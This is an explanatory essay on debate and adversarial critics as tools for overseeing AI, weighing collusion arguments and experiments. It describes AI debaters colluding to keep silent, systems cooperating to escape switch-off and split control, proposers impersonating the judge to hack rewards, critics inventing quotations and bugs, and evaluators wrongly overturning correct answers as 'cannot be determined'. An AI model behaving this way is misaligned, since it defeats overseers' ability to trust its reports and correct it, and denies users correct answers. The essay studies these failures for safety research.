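*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says debate's central assumption is that telling the truth is easier than lying. The paper leaves open whether this holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

A reasonable argument for the assumption is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent chooses which part to challenge. In *recursive debate*, the proposer splits a large claim into smaller ones, the critic picks one to dispute, and the two repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. If the large claim is false, at least one of the smaller ones should be false too. For example, a dispute over "this migration is safe" might narrow to "the backup is complete" and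 then to "the backup includes the access rights", which the manager can look up.

However, the critic has to know where the flaw is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), written after a project in which people took part in many debates, describes how a dishonest debater can present an *obfuscated argument*, a long case for a false conclusion in which some step is wrong but neither side can tell which.

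The standard example is about prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor no larger than 92, so the proposer splits the claim into three:

- No number from 2 to 30 divides 8,633.
- No number from 31 to 60 divides it.
- No number from 61 to 92 divides it.

The last claim is false, since 8,633 = 89 × 97. The critic can discover this because the number is small. For a number of several hundred digits, a quick test can prove that it isn't prime without revealing a divisor, and no known method finds one in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The critic then knows that the argument is wrong but can't say which part, and the proposer may not know either.

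A critic who says "one of these steps is false, but I can't find it" may be honest, but a dishonest critic could say the same about any sound argument. If the judge accepts such complaints, no long argument can win, but if the judge ignores them, obfuscated arguments win. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the dishonest side's strategy takes little computation, while the honest side faces a problem it can't feasibly solve.

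*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) turns the critic into an *estimator*. The proposer still splits its claim into parts, and the estimator states how likely each part is to be true. The proposer can then dispute an estimate, and both sides earn rewards in every round.

Suppose the argument that a migration is safe has 100 parts, one of them is false, and no feasible computation can tell it apart from the others. A critic that must choose one part to attack has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. A critic that estimates probabilities can instead give each part a 99% chance of being true. These estimates imply that about one part is false, which is enough reason to distrust a conclusion that needs all 100. The proposer can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, because it doesn't know where the false part is either. The critic can therefore justifiably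 doubt the argument as a whole without locating the fault.

The protection has a drawback for honest proposers. The proof assumes that a true claim has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. A sound plan that needs all 100 parts to hold doesn't have one. An estimator that gives each part 99% is only slightly wrong about each, but the small errors combine to produce the same verdict as before. The result therefore makes it harder for bad arguments to win, but doesn't guarantee that every good argument can win. It also favours plans that can tolerate errors. If the company keeps the old database for a month, the migration can survive an error about the backup, and its safety no longer depends on 100 claims all being true.

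A change to a large software system can rest on hundreds of claims about how its parts interact, and a critic may suspect a fault that would take weeks to find. The judge could recognise a decisive objection, but that doesn't help if the critic can't state one.

### Whether the players play against each other

The game also assumes that each player pursues its own reward. If the players have any goals outside the game, both might do better by working together. If the critic keeps quiet about step 4 today, the proposer might help it in return tomorrow, or both might get an outcome that neither the manager nor the company wants. Whether today's models collude like this depends mostly on habits they learned from feedback. The larger dispute is about future systems that reason much better than people.

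In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion fragile. He republished the section, with new comments, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. It lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposite conditions that hinder it. A model that reviews its own plan meets most of the conditions that help it.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | One model reviewing its own plan |
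|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Two roles |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | One honest objection can ruin it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | The same weights |
| Free communication | Narrow channels | Often the same conversation |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Single decisions, little visibility | Depends on what the agent remembers |
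| Everyone knows the situation | Knowledge differs | Usually the same knowledge |

Drexler's strongest point is that a careful developer would want these hindrances to collusion anyway. When several different systems propose plans, the manager has better options to choose from. Several different critics catch more faults, and any one of them can expose a deal among the others. Each needs only the information relevant to its task. If the developer runs fixed models that keep no memory between problems, a critic has no past favours to return. More capable systems should also be better at predicting that colluding with so many unfamiliar systems is risky.

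Drexler also claims that he needs to show only that collusion fails in some arrangements, so an example in which it succeeds doesn't refute him. Ruling out the whole approach would require showing that collusion succeeds in every possible arrangement. He accepts that copies of one model need special care and that a designer should sometimes count them as a single source of information. In *The Open Agency Model*, he adds that his scheme describes roles, and that very capable models could fill any of them. So separating the proposer from the critic doesn't by itself provide the diversity that his argument needs.

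Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejects this in an exchange with Drexler. Suppose people set 20 systems far more intelligent than themselves against each other. If the systems would all be better off cooperating than betraying one another, he thinks it presumptuous to expect the designers' incentives to stop them. They may find a way to cooperate that no designer thought of, and they wouldn't need to communicate. Each could simulate a range of minds that the others might have, estimate how likely those minds are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. People can't model the systems that well, so they can't join the agreement.

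On his account, the systems also don't need similar aims to collude, only aims that aren't exact opposites. Suppose two systems want to use the world's resources for different purposes, and people may soon switch both off. If they cooperate, they can escape and toss a coin for control. If each merely prefers its own goals, half a chance of control is better than none, so both gain from the deal. In a truly zero-sum contest, each would consider its rival's victory as bad as its own victory is good, so a fair coin toss would be worth no more to either than both being switched off.

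This is a problem for debate in particular. The designer can easily reward one debater with J and the other with 1 − J, but that only fixes the rewards in training. The systems may end up with other aims, and Yudkowsky thinks that producing two systems with exactly opposite aims would take far more control over training than anyone has. He also dislikes building AIs to catch each other's deceptions, because that teaches them to think about minds and deceit, which he would rather a powerful system not do at all.

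Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof. He agrees that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems would include one that defects, and he could believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate. But he doubts that weaker systems could do enough to keep the world safe from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler replies that weaker systems could do a great deal of engineering, planning and testing of defences, and that language models trained on prediction show that a system can be very capable without having aims of its own.

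A small calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose a critic gives up 0.48 points by keeping quiet about step 4. If every other critic keeps quiet too, which happens with probability q, it gets something it values at v. If anyone talks, the developers retrain it, at a cost of k. Silence then pays when

qv > 0.48 + (1 − q)k

Suppose v = 100, k = 20, and 20 other critics each keep quiet with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, q is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The left side is about 12 and the right side about 18, so the critic should speak. If all 20 reason alike and reach the same decision, q stays at 0.9, the left side is 90 and the right side is about 2.5, so the critic should keep quiet.

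Drexler expects the first value of q because he would build the critics to differ. He also doubts that v has to be large, since a system built for one task may have no goals outside it. Yudkowsky expects something near 0.9, because very capable systems would predict one another however differently they were trained. The number of critics matters only if their decisions are at least partly independent. Tests on current models can't settle this disagreement. In the peer-verification game, collusion often formed again when a newcomer joined, even one based on a different model, but approval rewarded both players, so the game didn't test opposed rewards.

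A third view comes from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad's December 2022 proposal for building powerful AI out of separate, checkable parts.

It appears in a comment that is very likely davidad's own, since he had said he would post questions and answers there himself. He finds Drexler convincing that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. For an unconstrained two-player game, such as debate, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become superintelligent.

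On that view, using one model as both proposer and critic is the cheapest arrangement to build and the one that least deserves trust as models improve. Drexler's argument doesn't justify trusting it, because the arrangement meets most of the conditions he lists as helping collusion. A company that relies on it for a dangerous step needs some protection that still works if the critic doesn't report a problem.

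davidad suggests a second principle that can provide this. He prefers procedures in which a clever AI can affect how quickly the answer arrives but can't affect whether it is correct. For the database plan, a program could block the deletion until it has run a test restore itself and found every record. The agent's skill would then determine how soon the backup passes, and a silent critic couldn't get an incomplete one through.

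## How adversarial critics perform when tested

Researchers can tell whether a critic helped only if they know which answers were right. Most experiments with adversarial critics therefore use mathematics, programming or puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Researchers track the *win rate*, which is how often the proposer convinces the judge, and the *accuracy*, which is how often the proposer's answer is correct. If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, the proposer's answers have become more persuasive and less reliable.

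### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Training two players against each other is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated it in 2026 by sampling many arguments and selecting among them. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both proposer and critic, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge. The 28 questions came from three sources:

- LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with hidden tests
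- ARC-AGI-1, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids
- miniF2F, theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step

The researchers picked questions that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500. The judge read each exchange and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. Its score was the probability it assigned to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

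Once the pool exists, the effect of best-of-N selection follows from a formula. If the pool holds P solutions and one of them ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance that best-of-n picks it is

(r/P)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/P)ⁿ

The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, about 18% when n is 10 and about 33% when n is 20. The critic's selection works the same way but favours critiques that leave the solution with a low score. Suppose three critiques of a solution leave it with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Without selection, the solution's value is the average, 0.53. If the critic uses the more damaging of two random draws, the value falls to 0.40. The proposer then selects solutions by these values, which approximates the minimax game of the previous section.

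Selecting solutions on the judge's score alone raised the win rate in coding but lowered accuracy. On the ARC puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so following a weak judge's preferences doesn't always reduce accuracy. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy in both coding and Lean.

A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further in coding and on ARC. In Lean, it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate, possibly because the judge had to decide by reading whether each command in a proof would work and may have trusted a confident defence too much when it couldn't check. The general pattern held for 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet solved only some of the time, and for several other debaters and judges.

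### Whether harsher critiques help

Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of the critic's ordinary output made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. Selecting the best rebuttals made almost no difference either. Arcadia Alignment concludes that a prompted critic was enough on most of these questions.

However, the prompted critic was already hostile. Its prompt gave it the sole job of arguing that the solution was wrong, and included the line "You are forbidden from conceding." In the previous section's terms, the study compared a devil's advocate with an adversarial critic and found no clear difference. It didn't include a neutral reviewer, so it can't show whether the hostility itself was useful.

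The researchers call their null result inconclusive because their method could have missed a small benefit. If the proposer's selection is weak, there are few solutions to choose between, so even a perfect critic can improve accuracy only a little. If the critic's selection is weak, it hardly changes the ranking of the solutions. Stronger selection by the critic could change the ranking more, but the estimate becomes noisy because it relies on a handful of extreme critiques from a limited pool. A benefit might also appear only with harder questions, or once the proposer has begun to game the prompted critic.

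The average also hides differences between questions. Selecting harsher critiques helped on five of the ten coding questions, because the stronger critiques included a worked example on which the program failed. Selection hurt on another question, where no critique found a working counterexample. In the most damaging critique, the critic tried a case, saw that the program handled it, and asserted that a larger case would break it.

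In one published success, the strong critique correctly rejected a program's formula but miscalculated the answer itself. The program had to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The simplest case where the critiques differ is three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle. The right answer is 5, since the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average. The program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, found no error in this case, and left the solution with a score of 0.59. The strong critique calculated 4, said the formula was wrong, and brought the score down to zero. The judge could answer with only one word, so it had no room to check the arithmetic, and selection rewarded the critique that sounded definite.

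A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post compares two uses of extra critiques, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques and keeping the most damaging critique. With the same number of samples, averaging had a large effect, while selecting for damage added little except in coding with a rebuttal. The finding that "a prompted critic was enough" therefore applies to scores averaged over many critiques of each solution. A manager who reads a single critique of the database plan gets much less information.

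### Training the proposer and critic against each other

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used actual training, which selection only imitates, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts determine the reward. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

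The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not in the debate training. For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and on the answer key directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
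| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a gain of two points. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because a company without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and needs a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and later almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the proposer did not develop most of these tricks.

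Some of the delay may come from the training settings. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly would also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. This is less of a concern in the experiments with a weakened judge, because they compare two arrangements that both train two players. The researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed accurate for longer with a critique and a rebuttal than with a critique alone. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

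Results differ on whether the critic must train along with the proposer. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not train with the proposer did no better than having no critic, or did worse, and they concluded that training both together is essential. In the best-of-N selection experiments, however, a fixed critic was enough.

Both findings could hold, because a proposer in training can learn a trick on one problem and use it on every other, as the impersonation shows. A fixed critic never learns to counter the trick. Best-of-N, by contrast, only picks among solutions that already exist. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect general tricks for gaming the judge. A prompted critic may therefore be enough for a team that only filters an agent's plans, while a team that trains on the verdicts has more reason to train the critic too.

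Rewards also outweighed instructions during training. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, while another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. After training, both critics behaved the same way. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A proposer told to give wrong answers soon solved the problems instead, because that won more often. The researchers describe this as a mild test. A model that had acquired a hidden aim in earlier training might not give it up as easily.

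Such training went less well in a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, according to Kenton and colleagues. It used easier mathematics problems and also raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. A key difference is that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its task at the start, which Kenton's team thinks led Wells's team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. Kenton's team also used more capable models, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

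### Invented and trivial objections

A critic that almost never concedes will attack a lot of sound work. When about 75% of the solutions are correct, as they were near the peak of the DeepMind training, it attacks three right answers for every wrong one. Two standard measures describe the cost:

- precision = true objections ÷ all objections raised
- recall = faults the critic names ÷ all faults in the plan

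The database plan has the five faults listed earlier, including the early deletion. Suppose a cautious critic raises three objections and a hostile one raises ten.

| Critic | Objections | True | Precision | Recall | Names the early deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 3 | 100% | 60% | No |
| Hostile | 10 | 4 | 40% | 80% | Yes |

The cautious critic has perfect precision because weak objections count as true, but it is useless to the manager. If only objections that would change the decision count, the cautious critic scores 0 out of 3 and the hostile one 1 out of 10. A manager who spends 15 minutes on each objection needs two and a half hours to check the hostile critic's list, which is time worth spending to keep the database. The list becomes a problem when the judge believes or dismisses all of it without checking.

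Invented objections can discredit a true one that follows them, as with the false starts in the previous section. Suppose a judge thinks a critic is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of its objections true, or careless, with 30% true. The judge should give the first objection a 60% chance of being true. After two false alarms, the chance that the critic is careful drops to 2%, and the judge should give the third objection only a 31% chance. A judge that reasons correctly may therefore still let a real fault through.

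With a weakened judge that was too trusting, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. With the normal judge, it pointed out steps that the solution really had skipped, or quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes.

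The critic could also win by writing more. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but a subtle error may take more words than that to explain. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts it.

OpenAI ran into the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to find errors in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques on whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones.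 CriticGPT learned from the overall ratings, so it was rewarded for the quality of its critiques and not for getting code rejected, which makes it closer to an independent critic than an adversarial one.

On code with errors that models had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. On the inserted bugs, the figure was over 80%, and CriticGPT caught far more of them than the contractors did. But longer critiques, which catch more, were also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 samples per answer and keeping the critique with the highest value of

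quality score + w × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has a quality score of 2.0 and criticises three passages, and another scores 1.2 and criticises six. Each criticised passage adds w to the total. With w = 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 1.8, so the first critique ranks higher. With w = 0.5, they are 3.5 and 4.2, so the second does. OpenAI describes this as a way of choosing how aggressively to look for problems. A company would want a high w for an irreversible step such as a deletion, and a low one for a routine change.

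Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often removed comments and seldom added any. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented ones. This only works if the person can recognise an invented bug, and the answers in this study were short.

### When doubt makes an answer worse

An unfounded objection does direct harm when the critic can also rewrite the answer. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had six models draft an answer as an assistant, then give a final answer as a critical evaluator, all in one response. The evaluator's instructions drew on ethics, law or psychology, or just asked it to reflect. The researchers used 817 questions about popular misconceptions and 1,100 about social stereotypes. Some of the stereotype questions include enough information to answer them, and others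 don't.

The psychological evaluator looks for bias and overconfidence. With Gemma 3 27B, it raised accuracy on misconception questions from 67.1% to 73.2%, correcting 75 answers and spoiling 25. It lowered accuracy on stereotype questions from 90.0% to 83.9%, correcting 59 answers and spoiling 126. In 122 of those 126, it replaced a right answer with a wrong "cannot be determined". In one case, the text said that one neighbour was unemployed and the other was an engineer at a technology company. Asked which neighbour worked as a developer, the model first chose the engineer, then withdrew that answer on the grounds that engineers are not always developers.

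These are the paper's headline figures, and they come from one model with one evaluator. Both Llama 4 models improved on both sets of questions with every evaluator. Gemma 27B changed only three of its stereotype answers when the prompt simply asked it to reflect. Telling a model to be suspicious can therefore do harm, but how much depends on the model and the task.

A critic can also invent its evidence, and in one case the result looked convincing enough that the paper presents a wrong correction as a success. Asked which recent US president had never been *Time*'s Person of the Year, the model correctly answered Gerald Ford. The critic then claimed that Ford had received the title in 1974 and changed the answer to Donald Trump. Ford never received it, and Trump did in 2016.

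### Rewarding only objections that hold up

The team behind *DeepSeekMath-V2* added its second check, mentioned earlier, because of a problem in training a model to grade mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader earned

1 − |its score − the experts' score|

A grader that correctly gave a flawed proof 0 got the full reward even when the error it cited didn't exist. The team therefore used experts' ratings of the grader's criticisms to train a second checker, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the cited errors exist and justify the score. The grader's reward became the product of the mark for its score and the meta-verifier's mark for its criticisms, so it gets no reward if the meta-verifier catches an invented error, even if the score is right.

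With this change, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured this quality, so part of the gain could come from criticisms that it overrates.

The team applied the same idea to self-critique. When its proof-writing model had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. In the new training, the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the honesty of the self-assessment for 24%. For a response in the right format, this gives:

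| Proof | Model's assessment of it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Names the real flaws | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

False approval is now the worst choice, and a model that can't write a correct proof still gains by admitting it. Experts judged that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real gaps in its own proofs. The system used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof. The competition results don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed.

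Other training methods reward the critic for adding something the proposer lacked. In *MADA-RL* (2026), the main part of the critic's training signal is

2 × (critic's correctness − proposers' average accuracy)

If only a quarter of the proposers' answers are right, a correct critic earns a reward of 1.5. If all are right, a correct critic earns nothing and a wrong one loses 2, which penalizes needless objections. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model to solve problems and to choose between conflicting solutions, and rewards correctness in both tasks. Both methods do without opposed rewards but need an answer key during training.

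An answer key may not be enough to train a critic well if the critic has to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train their critic in two further ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. In the database plan, a critic might detect that the deletion comes too early and still fail to convince a manager who has already decided that the backup is safe.

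### Critiques of critiques, and the same effort spent on voting

A judge who can't assess a plan directly might still be able to compare two critiques of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging gets easier with each added level of critique in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. The first critic reads two answers to a question and decides what the right answer is. The second reads both answers and two such critiques, and a third can read two critiques of critiques. None of the critics has a stake in the outcome.

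Extra levels of critique also take extra work, and simple voting might do just as well with the same amount of work. The researchers count each answer or critique as one unit of effort, so a critique of critiques takes five units (two answers, two critiques and the final judgement). They compare it with a vote among five answers and with a vote among three critiques of two answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that people got right, with 64 questions per task.

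| Task | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The critique of critiques never scored below the better vote, but outside mathematics it led by at most about one question, which is worth 1.6 points. Ordinary critiques followed by a vote already provided most of the benefit over a vote among answers. The researchers tried a third level of critique on two tasks, and it beat the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 points in English reading and 2.6 in mathematics.

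Critiques helped people judge the work of models that outperformed them. On hard mathematics questions, people alone got 43.8% right. They got 70.3% right after reading Qwen2.5 72B's critiques of its own answers, while those critiques were right 61.7% of the time. Adding another level of critique lowered people's accuracy to 65.6%. The experiments did not include an equal-effort vote for comparison.

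Models gained much less from judging critiques. Across several models and five sets of questions, critiques and critiques of critiques mostly did not improve on the accuracy of the first answers. Qwen2.5 14B was a partial exception. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Arcadia Alignment also compared debate with giving the proposer extra room to think, as much as the longest critique and rebuttal would have used. Debate still produced more accurate answers on coding and ARC, but extra thinking did better in Lean, perhaps because long proofs depend on working through many steps in order. In coding without a critic, letting the judge reason before its verdict raised accuracy, but by less than the stronger debaters' arguments did.

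A critic's value seems to depend on what it knows that the judge doesn't. According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and others found in 2026 that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues found something similar when they used critiques to train a scoring model. Self-critiques by a model stronger than the final critic generally improved the result, but those by a weaker model were less useful than having the final critic assess the answers directly. A manager who has never moved a database would gain more from the agent's critique than an experienced administrator would, and the administrator might do better to read the five steps first.
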